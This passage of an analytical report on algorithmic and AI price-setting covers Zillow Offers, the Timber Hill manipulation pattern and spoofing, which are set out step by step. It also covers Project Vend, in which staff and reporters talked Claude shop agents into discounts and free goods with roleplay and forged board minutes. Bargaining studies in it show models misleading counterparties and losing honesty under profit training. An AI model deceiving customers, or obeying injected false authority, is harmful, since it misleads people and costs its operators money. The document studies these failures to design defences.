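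Zillow explained the closure differently. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. Zillow also reported that it couldn't renovate and resell homes fast enough. When it paused purchases two weeks earlier, it had blamed a shortage of labor and builders (Fortune, 2021). A housing economist quoted in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* thought the pandemic had broken everyone's price models.

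The write-down is consistent with both bad forecasts and adverse selection, since either would leave a company holding homes it paid too much for. Zillow could tell them apart by checking what homes later sold for when their owners had refused its offers. If forecasting was the whole problem, its valuations of those homes should be too high by about as much as its valuations of the homes it bought. If sellers were exploiting its mistakes, the overvaluation should be larger for the homes it bought.

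Some evidence suggests that bad forecasts were not Zillow's only problem. Prices were rising in most markets in 2021, which should have helped any company holding thousands of homes. Buchak and colleagues also note that other iBuyers, who faced the same uncertainty, appear to have cut their purchases late that year. They decline to say why Zillow kept expanding. Most likely, forecasting errors, sellers' private knowledge and slow renovation all contributed, and Zillow made each problem more expensive by buying three times as many homes as it sold.

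Algorithmic home buying has remained difficult. In an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, who co-wrote the iBuyer study, reports that Redfin closed its program in 2022 and that Opendoor has had persistently negative profit margins, generally between −5% and −15%. He allows that such businesses could become profitable as they grow. But in the study's model, a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value makes an iBuyer's market share collapse. Zillow Group's annual report for 2021 lists a median error for its public home-value estimate of 2.65% for listed homes and 7.26% for homes not on the market. Zillow Offers had more information than the public estimate uses, but many of its sellers had never listed their homes.

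### The Timber Hill trades

Traders can profit without knowing anything about an asset's value if they can predict how a dealer's quote will respond to their trades. Two Norwegian day traders showed this in 2007 and 2008. Their case reached Norway's Supreme Court, which described what they did in its judgment of May 2, 2012 (Norges Høyesterett, *HR-2012-00919-A*).

Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, ran a program that quoted buying and selling prices all day for several thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. The two traders, who didn't know each other, both noticed that it moved its quotes after every trade. The size of the trade made no difference, and neither did whether the trade used up all the shares on offer. Their pattern had three phases:

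1. Buy a fairly large block of shares at the program's selling price. The program then raised both of its prices.
2. Buy a small number of shares at the new price, leaving the rest of the offer untouched. The program withdrew the rest and raised both prices again. Repeat until its buying price is high enough.
3. Sell all the shares back to the program at the raised buying price. It lowered its prices with each sale, so the last shares fetched less than the first.

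They also ran the pattern in reverse, selling first and then buying back at a lower price. In an invented example, the program starts by buying at 99 and selling at 101, and it moves both prices by 1 after any trade.

| Trade | Shares | Price | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a block | 1,000 | 101 | −101,000 |
| Make four small purchases | 10 each | 102, 103, 104, 105 | −4,140 |
| Sell half | 520 | 104 | +54,080 |
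| Sell the rest | 520 | 103 | +53,560 |
| Gain | | | +2,500 |

Buying the 40 shares in phase two costs little but raises the price of the other 1,000. In practice, the traders had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else's orders disturbed the price, and they sometimes lost money. The prosecution listed 42 episodes for one trader, with gross gains of 243,000 kroner, and 30 for the other, with gross gains of 156,442 kroner. Both traders averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per episode.

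A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010, an appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two. The judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. But the majority found, with some doubt, that the conduct wasn't serious enough to be unlawful. It noted that expert witnesses and others in the market considered the practice acceptable, that the men had traded openly and given no false information, and that they were too small to do the wider market much harm. It also noted that their trades had led Timber Hill to stop its irrational adjustments, and it was reluctant to use criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a program. A firm may sensibly leave a flaw in its program when fixing it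 would cost more than the flaw does.

The dissenting judges thought the men had no legitimate purpose, since the men created artificial prices only to profit from them. The judges also rejected the comparison between the program and an ordinary bad trader. A person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, but the program could not correct itself and carried on for months until the people responsible noticed.

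The law may not protect a setter from this kind of trading, so its builders have to put the protection in the quoting rule. That protection has two parts.

The first safeguard is to make the quote respond to volume. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) extends the Glosten-Milgrom approach to trades of different sizes and shows that the size of a trade should affect the price, because it changes what others believe the asset is worth. In the example, suppose the program moved its prices by 0.001 per share instead of 1 per trade, and charged the current price for each share. Selling 1,040 shares would then lower the quote by exactly as much as buying them had raised it, so the traders would lose the full spread of 2 on every share, or 2,080 in total.

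Charging a trader for the price movement their order causes is as important as moving the price. If the program filled the whole first order at 101 and then raised its prices by 3, its buying price would be 102, and the trader could immediately sell everything back at a profit. A useful test is whether a trader could make money from the dealer, when nobody else trades, through any sequence of purchases and sales that leaves the trader's holdings unchanged. Glosten-Milgrom quotes don't allow this if all trades are the same size. With m = 0.2, the dealer sells once at 60 and then moves its quotes to 50 and 69.2, so a buyer who immediately sells back loses 10.

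The quote should also move in proportion to order size. If it moves with the square root of order size instead, and an order for 100 shares moves it by 1, then a single-share order moves it by 0.1 and a hundred of them move it by 10. A trader can therefore push the price up with single-share purchases, then sell all 100 shares in one order that lowers it by only 1.

Software can find such openings without help. In a simulated market, *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) trained a neural network with only 162 parameters, which learned to repeatedly accumulate shares, push the price and sell out. The network averaged a return of 50% over 20 test runs. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) also found that a trading program with no model of how the market worked could learn profitable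 manipulation from a fairly small set of simulated trades, provided that prices weren't too volatile.

The second part is to remember who traded. With m = 0.2, one purchase should raise the dealer's estimate of the asset from 50 to 60, and a second purchase by a different trader should raise it to 69.2. If the same trader makes the second purchase, the dealer may learn nothing new from it, because uninformed buyers also split up their orders, and the estimate should stay at 60. On an exchange, the dealer may not be able to identify the trader. The court noted that other participants in Oslo could see only that the orders came through the same broker. A program could still have treated a burst of small purchases through one broker as a single order when each left most of the offer untouched.

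### Spoofing and traders who exploit trends

The Norwegian traders moved the quote with real purchases. A trader can also move it by *spoofing*, which means placing orders to give a false impression of supply or demand, intending to cancel them before they trade. This can be cheaper than phase two of the Timber Hill pattern because the trader doesn't have to buy anything to move the price.

Dealers are exposed to spoofing if their quotes depend on unfilled orders. Suppose other traders are offering to buy 100 shares at 99 and to sell 100 shares at 101. Because the two sides are equal, a dealer's program puts the fair price halfway between, at 100, and offers to buy at 0.50 below that, or 99.50. A spoofer then adds an order to buy 900 shares at 99. Buy orders now make up ten-elevenths of the waiting shares, so the program moves its estimate to ten-elevenths of the way from 99 to 101, or 100.82,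 and raises its buying price to 100.32. The spoofer sells to it at that price, then cancels the order for 900.

US law has explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010, and the Norwegian ban also covers orders that give misleading signals. A spoofer would have trouble arguing, as the Oslo traders did, that their orders gave no false information. Despite these bans, a dealer's program should give much less weight to unfilled orders than to completed trades, and almost none to orders from accounts that usually cancel.

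Other traders can also push prices. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and a colleague in Hong Kong have simulated AI traders that exploit investors who buy because a price is rising. As Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation, and updates it after every trade. Simple versions only react to past results, while more advanced ones also anticipate how their actions will affect later prices.

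In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), advanced trading programs learned, without communicating, to buy together after good news and push the price higher than the news justified. Trend followers bought in, and the programs sold to them as the price came back down. Dou explains that such cooperation is difficult because each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others once the price is far too high. If the price never gets that high, the others have little means of punishing a speculator that stops cooperating. The programs got around this with rules triggered by price levels. They settled on the destabilizing strategy when trend following was strong.

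These results come from a simulated market, and there is no direct evidence yet that AI traders do this in real ones. Goldstein points out that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. He also argues that the simulations should carry over to real markets, because being in an experiment doesn't change how a program behaves. That removes one common weakness of laboratory studies, but the number of trend followers, their behavior and the strength of the competition are still assumptions. The Timber Hill judgment is evidence from a real market, though it concerns people exploiting a crude program.

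A dealer can check its own exposure without waiting for better evidence. If its program raises quotes because prices have been rising, the program is itself a trend follower, and a group of traders could exploit it in the same way.

### Spreads, inventory limits and adversarial training

To set its spread, a dealer must estimate what share of its customers are informed. It can do this by comparing the midpoint of its quotes at each trade with the asset's price some time later. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, the asset is worth 50(1 + m) on average after a customer buys, so the price later moves against the dealer by an average of 50m, which is the half-spread it needs. If the dealer makes this estimate separately for each kind of asset, it can quote wide spreads only where it needs them. An iBuyer could do the same for older homes or unusual designs, and stop making instant offers where the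 required discount would deter every owner of a good home.

An *inventory limit* caps how much of an asset the dealer may hold or owe. It limits the losses from bad quotes but doesn't improve the quotes. A dealer that wrongly quotes 50 for both prices can lose at most 5,000 if its limit is 100 units. Had Zillow capped its purchases in the third quarter of 2021 at one and a half times its sales, it would have bought about 4,500 homes instead of 9,680. At the same loss per home, the write-down would have been about half as large. A limit tied to sales also restricts purchases whether the problem comes from bad forecasts, informed sellers or a shortage of builders.

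Some dealers also lower both prices as their holdings grow, to attract buyers and discourage sellers. This adjustment is another predictable response to trades, so it has to pass the same round-trip test as the rest of the quoting rule. A limit on how fast quotes can move would also have slowed the Timber Hill traders.

Dealers can also train a quoting program against an adversary. The designer first trains the quoting program in a simulation with ordinary customers, then trains a second program only to make the dealer lose money. The quoting program then trains again on a mixture of ordinary customers and the adversary, and the two programs alternate training until the adversary stops finding profitable attacks. If the quote moved by a fixed amount per trade, an adversary would probably soon find something like the three-phase pattern, since a 162-parameter network found a similar one.

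The resulting program is more cautious, so ordinary customers get worse prices. In the earlier table, a dealer who expects 20% of traders to be informed can break even with a half-spread of 12.5. If the true share is 30%, the dealer loses 4.7 for each trader who asks for a quote. An adversary that can raise the share to 30% would push the dealer to a half-spread of at least 21.4, which avoids that loss but drives away 43% of uninformed customers instead of 25%. The designer has to decide how strong an adversary to allow, because with no limit the program would learn to quote prices that nobody accepts.

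The training adversary also needs to be able to do everything real traders can do. A quoting program trained only against completed trades learns nothing about spoofing, and one trained against an adversary with a single account may still fail against a trader with several.

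## When a language model sets the price and customers argue with it

Most of the tactics in the earlier sections require the counterparty to give something up. A buyer who refuses a good offer goes without the item, and the Oslo traders had to buy shares before they could push the quote up. When the setter is a language model that chats with customers, a customer can plead poverty, claim to speak for the boss or attach a forged document, and lose nothing if the attempt fails. Such messages also provide very little information. A buyer who accepts a price of 0.60 shows that the item is worth at least that much to them, but a customer can claim to have a rival offer without having one.

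Customers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying for free. If a model refuses 99% of unjustified requests, a customer who makes 140 separate requests has a 76% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice they aren't, since one refusal may make the next more likely, while a very long conversation may make the model more likely to agree. Still, a failure rate that looks low per message can be high per customer. One success can also benefit other customers if it produces a discount code or a price cut for everyone.

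The learning rules for auctions and posted prices limit how far a bid can move later prices, so they don't protect against a persuasive message, which moves the current price.

### Project Vend

The best-known test of a language model that sets prices is Project Vend. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept its own notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

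Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and other customers then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Claudius offered staff a 25% discount, which loses 5 on every sale of an item that costs 80 and is listed at 100. When an employee questioned the point of the discount, given that 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

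Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. The inventory system showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices rose, customers waited longer, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts these required procedures among the changes that helped most.

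Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole payment, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

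The 80% fall is poor evidence that supervision works, because Anthropic had also improved the prompts and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Employees then tried other tricks. One proposed that the shop lock in a January price for onions, and Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price was higher. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them US law bans onion futures. Another employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the CEO agent. Claudius believed the claim and announced that a member of staff had been elected the real CEO.

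### Forged board minutes

Anthropic then lent both versions of the shop to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the first version, running on Sonnet 3.7, resisted pressure from customers while only a few people could message it, but less so after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced two hours of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. The shop had started with $1,000 and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

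The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused price cuts for a while. Then the first reporter posted a document describing the shop as a company with a legal duty to provide fun, along with minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked like a fraud. Seymour at first sensibly asked for confirmation from named people and said that nobody should act on the minutes without it. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

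The newer model recognized the forgery and the supervisor proposed the right check, but neither helped because the check existed only as text in a conversation, where later text could outweigh it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the *context window*, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up and that the model lost track of its instructions. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than its public versions, so the test may overstate how easily those would fail. But the reporters were mostly playing for snacks, and someone who could resell the goods would have tried harder.

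Andon Labs has since opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it. The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that the shop has no price labels, so customers have to ask Luna for each price by phone. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that the shop was losing money fast. The coverage is mostly about odd stock, high prices and staffing mistakes, so it provides little evidence on whether customers can still talk a newer model into lower prices.

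### Bargaining with private information

Controlled experiments can separate persuasion from the other ways of losing money. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of identical models bargain over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and these limits always left room for a deal. For up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit and ran 320 trials for each of five models.

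In the experiment, the side that knew the other's limit did worse than an even split with every model, even though that knowledge ought to help. For example, if a seller will take $1.50 for a bag of rice and the buyer will pay up to $2.50, a seller who knows both numbers could hold out for a price near $2.50.

| Model | Seller's share of the joint gain when only the seller knows both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knows both limits |
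|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% |

With Sonnet 4.6, the informed rice seller would get about $1.79. When both sides knew both limits, the same model split the gain almost evenly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side moved towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening offer, which went unchallenged because it rested on no factual claim.

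The informed side also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, as judge, scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness even against one's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. Uninformed agents scored 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale of credulity, slightly more trusting than neutral. One of these models could therefore misstate a shop's costs to customers without getting the shop a better price.

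*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested who gains when a negotiating agent knows the other side's priorities. Agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, color and warranty, and some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Most of the tests used Qwen3-235B, whose written reasoning the researchers could read. Informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but failed to use them to their advantage. On a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is the best possible, telling only the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's result from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though a drop of that size could be chance.

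Sellers tended to use the information to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did. A setter should therefore name the first price, based on its own cost and demand data, rather than ask the customer for an offer.

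### Loss-making contracts and differences between vendors

The largest of these studies, Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a supplier bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompt told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money.

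That instruction requires some arithmetic. In the low-demand case, the buyer expects customers to want 40 units, give or take 10, and resells each for 60. Selling a full order of 40 units would bring in 2,400, but demand sometimes falls short, so the buyer sells only 36 on average and takes in about 2,160. A buyer who agrees to pay 2,200 for the order therefore loses about 40 on average.

The weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. Most of the errors came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. Buyers who overestimated their revenue made about four in five of the errors.

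Stronger models created more value but didn't reliably keep a larger share of it. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When each company's best model sold to the other two companies' best models, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the profit, GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%. A firm choosing a model to set prices should test it as a seller against buyer models from several vendors, because a model that ranks high in general can still be a weak seller.

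### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

Between models from the same vendor, the stronger one usually wins. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

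For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The estimates may overstate the average gap somewhat, because the agents also chose whom to deal with, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

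The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05, where 4 is exactly fair). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A business whose model outbargains its customers' weaker agents may therefore see no rise in complaints, which makes complaints an unreliable way to detect this harm.

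### Opponents trained to bargain

A counterparty can do more than buy access to a strong model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a model acting as seller, using real price data from Amazon. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model to earn a higher score, which here was

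(budget − price paid) / |budget − seller's cost|.

A buyer who got the product at cost scored 1. Failing to agree scored 0, and offering more than the budget scored −1.

During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, then pushed so hard that sellers stopped agreeing, and then moderated its demands. Finally, it lowered its opening offers again but kept sellers negotiating and closed about 90% of possible deals. For one product with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and agreed to pay the full $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

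The researchers also told the seller to behave in different ways. The table gives the average score on products the buyer had not seen in training.

| Seller's manner | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Refusing nearly every offer | −0.37 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

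The trained buyer also scored 0.41 against GPT-5.4 as the seller, a model it had not trained against, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer scored 0.18. So a customer with a fairly small model and some training can take far more from a leading model than the leading model can take from a copy of itself. Real customers may do even better. Code in the training environment blocked any seller offer below cost, so this buyer could not learn to talk a seller past that limit. A buyer that practised on a shop whose limits exist only in a prompt could learn to do so.

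### Why models give ground

Anthropic suspects that Claudius conceded so much because its training had rewarded helpfulness, and so it ran the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. That fits the discount codes, and it also fits the car sellers that gave buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return, since a seller's role is close to an assistant's.

Several results don't fit the explanation that training for helpfulness makes models generous to customers. OpenAI's models favored sellers, and Liang and Xu use this difference to argue against any single explanation based on such training. In the grocery experiments, the informed side lost out whether it was buying or selling, and it misled the other side as it did so. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 0.40 to 0.38 when the seller begged, but to zero when the seller refused nearly every offer. When a customer offered Claudius $100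 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind, although accepting would have been both helpful and profitable.

Weak strategic reasoning explains more of the bargaining results, especially the models' failure to use good information and their tendency to stay close to the first price. But the weakness can't be a simple lack of ability, because a model that had scored close to zero beat GPT-5.4 after a short course of training. Most likely, these models can bargain, but their ordinary training did little to reward doing it well. Their helpfulness then determines what they do by default when a customer simply asks for a discount.

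Neither explanation applies to the forged minutes. Claudius treated them as suspect and reasoned correctly, but it could check a document only by reading more text, some of which came from the forger.

### What newer models have fixed

Language models have improved most at arithmetic and at keeping to a stated limit. Besides the fall in loss-making contracts, Liu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen buyer offered more than its budget in 10.4% of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never did. Below-cost pricing also became rarer in the office shop, though the tool that displayed costs probably helped as much as the newer model did.

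Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still conceded when they had more information than the other side. Long-running agents also still lose track of their own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. The best public evidence on false authority is the newsroom test of Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may resist that forgery, but a builder shouldn't assume so without testing it.

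### What prompts, training and a second model achieve

Telling a model to bargain hard does little. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. Among informed agents, the failure rate of negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

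Prompts that supply facts or require a specific step work better, as the second phase of Project Vend showed. Liang and Xu's prompts told both agents how costly delay was to each side, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the profit. Buyers got 71% of the profit when delay was costlier for the seller, and 40% when it was much costlier for the buyer. This effect is partly an artifact of the experiment, because both agents took the numbers as true, while a real customer has no reason to believe a shop that says it can wait indefinitely.

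Training has the largest effect on prices and creates the most risk for customers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only on profit. As a seller, it raised prices by 35% to 47% of the gap between the two sides' limits, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on a typical deal. The seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72, although nothing in the training rewarded lying. Its messages stayed bland and polite, so a reviewer who read only the chat could miss the change. Anyone who trains a price-setting model on profit should score its honesty before and after training, and compare its prices with what customers can afford.

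Training can also teach a model to respect a limit, but Liu and colleagues' buyer still went over budget in 0.1% of negotiations. At that rate, a system that handles 100,000 negotiations a day would break its limit 100 times a day. A price floor enforced in code blocks every sale below it.

A second model helps only if it fails in different cases from the first and neither can approve a price cut alone. Suppose each model accepts 10% of forged documents, independently of the other. If both must approve the cut, 1% of forgeries succeed. If the supervisor runs on the same model and reads the same conversation, it will probably accept most of the same forgeries, so closer to 10% will succeed. If either model can approve the cut alone, 19% succeed, which is worse than having no supervisor. Something like this happened in the newsroom, where Claudius spotted the fraud but Seymour, who outranked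 it, gave in.

A supervising model should therefore come from a different vendor and be able to block price cuts but not grant them. It should receive the item, its cost, the proposed price and the shop's written policy, but none of the customer's messages. A customer with a genuine special claim, such as a contract price, can prove it to a person or through a database that the customer can't edit.

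## Setting hard bounds on prices and their movement

A *hard bound* is a limit that code outside the learned system enforces and that the system cannot change. The simplest is a price floor, which holds no matter what a customer says to the model. Other hard bounds limit how fast a price may move, how much the system may sell, and how old its data may be. Together they cap the loss from a wrong price, and a builder can calculate that cap before launch.

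### The worst case before anyone looks

A *rate limit* is a hard bound on how far or how often a price may move. Suppose a shop lets its software change a price of 100 by at most 3% every six hours, and staff review prices once a day. The price can change four times between reviews. Four 3% rises would increase it by 12.6% (1.03⁴ = 1.126), while four 3% cuts would lower it to 88.53, which is 11.5% too low if 100 was right.

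The loss to plan for is

largest error per unit × most units the system can sell before someone stops it.

The second number should come from a cap on sales, because an underpriced item sells faster than usual. If the shop normally sells 1,000 units a day and its code halts sales at 1,500, the loss to plan for is 11.47 × 1,500, or about 17,200. This slightly overestimates the loss because the price takes 18 hours to reach its lowest point, though resellers who watch the price will wait for it.

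Halving the rate limit or the sales cap roughly halves this loss. Reviewing prices every 12 hours cuts it by three-quarters, to about 4,400, because the price can move only twice between reviews and the shop can sell only 750 units. The worst-case loss depends on the longest interval between reviews. If nobody reviews prices between Friday evening and Monday morning, ten cuts of 3% lower the price by 26%.

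A builder can also start from the loss the business can bear, L, and solve for the rate limit. With a price P, a sales cap Q and n moves between reviews, it is

1 − (1 − L / (P × Q))^(1/n).

For a loss of 5,000 in the daily-review example, the limit is 0.84% per move.

The time between moves matters as much as their size. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025) proposed letting software at Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, change a reference value by up to 5% every 14 days. Aave adopted a limit of 3% every three days, according to the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*. Over six weeks, the adopted limit allows a rise of 51%, compared with 16% under the original proposal, because the smaller moves can happen more often.

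### Choosing the other bounds

A price floor should come from data that counterparties can't influence, such as the item's cost plus the smallest margin the seller will accept. Otherwise a lone bidder can push the price almost to zero by bidding less than the item is worth to them, which costs the seller far more than a floor that is a little too high. A ceiling can come from the highest price the firm has recently charged or from prices in an outside market.

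Limits on a price's level and movement also catch large errors. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* describes an AI-coauthored update that made another crypto lender, Moonwell, value a token at $1.12 instead of around $2,200. The error left Moonwell with $1.8 million in loans it could not recover. Even a loose rule, such as refusing any single move of more than 50%, would have blocked that price.

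The same loss calculation can be used to cap volume or exposure. If the price could be wrong by up to 10 per unit and the business can bear a loss of 5,000, the system may sell at most 500 units between reviews. For a dealer, the cap should apply to holdings, as in the earlier discussion of inventory limits.

Limits per counterparty stop one customer from using up the whole cap, but they work only if the firm can tell when several accounts belong to the same customer. The fraudster who took $30,000 from a digital lender in one day used 30 SIM cards. A limit of $100 per new account would have limited the loss to $3,000, but someone with 300 SIM cards could still have taken $30,000. A lender also needs a cap on what it lends to all new accounts together.

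An input should expire once the market could have moved further than the setter can tolerate. Prices that wander at random move roughly in proportion to the square root of time, so a reasonable maximum age, in days, is

(tolerable error / (3 × typical daily movement))².

If a price typically moves 2% a day and the dealer can tolerate an error of 1%, a quote should expire after 1/36 of a day, or 40 minutes. That limit allows for a movement three times the typical size over 40 minutes, which covers nearly all ordinary movements but not a sudden crash.

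When an input expires or a bound blocks a price, the system needs a safe default. A shop can return to its list price, a dealer can stop quoting, and a lender can pass the application to a person. Using the last known price is dangerous if the feed failed because the market was moving fast. Stopping can also be costly, for instance when a lender needs to sell collateral before its value falls further.

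### Pre-trade controls in the EU and the US

Financial regulators already require several of these bounds. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, lists the controls that firms trading by algorithm must apply before an order reaches the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, specifies what brokers' controls must prevent but leaves brokers more freedom in designing them.

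| | EU regulation | US Market Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must apply it | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers and dealers that have, or give customers, direct access to a market |
| Price | Price collars, per order and over a set period | Rejection of orders outside price limits, per order or over a short period |
| Size | Maximum order value and maximum order volume | Rejection of orders outside size limits |
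| Repetition | Message limits, and a strategy that switches off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it | Rejection of orders that appear to be duplicates |
| Exposure | Market and credit risk limits | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker |
| Control over the limits | Exceptions only for a specific trade, after a check by risk staff and approval by a designated person | Limits must stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control |

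The Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted principles in 2020 that require US futures exchanges to apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders.

Both the EU regulation and the Market Access Rule let the firm choose the numerical limits. The EU's cut-off for repeated executions is the more useful model for other price-setting systems, because it fixes how many moves a program can make before a person has to check it. A price collar also needs a reference price that the program's own trades can't shift. A 3% collar measured from the last trade lets a program raise the price by 12.6% in four trades, while one measured from the morning's price stops it at 3%.

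Neither set of rules covers shops, consumer lenders or companies that buy houses, so those businesses have to choose such limits for themselves.

### Letting code choose the number

In Project Vend, the same language model set prices and talked to customers, so a customer could persuade it to change a price. A builder can separate these roles by having code set the price and decide whether to accept an offer, while the language model only writes the messages.

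Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested this design in 115,125 simulated negotiations. A freight broker hires trucking companies, called carriers, and wants to pay as little as possible. For each load, a pricing model supplies a lowest rate, a target and a maximum. The broker starts near the lowest rate and raises its offer over T = 10 rounds:

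offer in round t = lowest + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − lowest).

β sets how quickly the broker concedes. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the target, measured relative to the lowest rate, so the broker concedes more slowly when it has more to gain. If the lowest rate is $1,000 and the target is $1,010, the gap is 1% and β is 3, so by round five the broker has offered 79% of the gap. If the target is $1,100, β is 0.3 and the broker has offered only 10% of the gap by that round.

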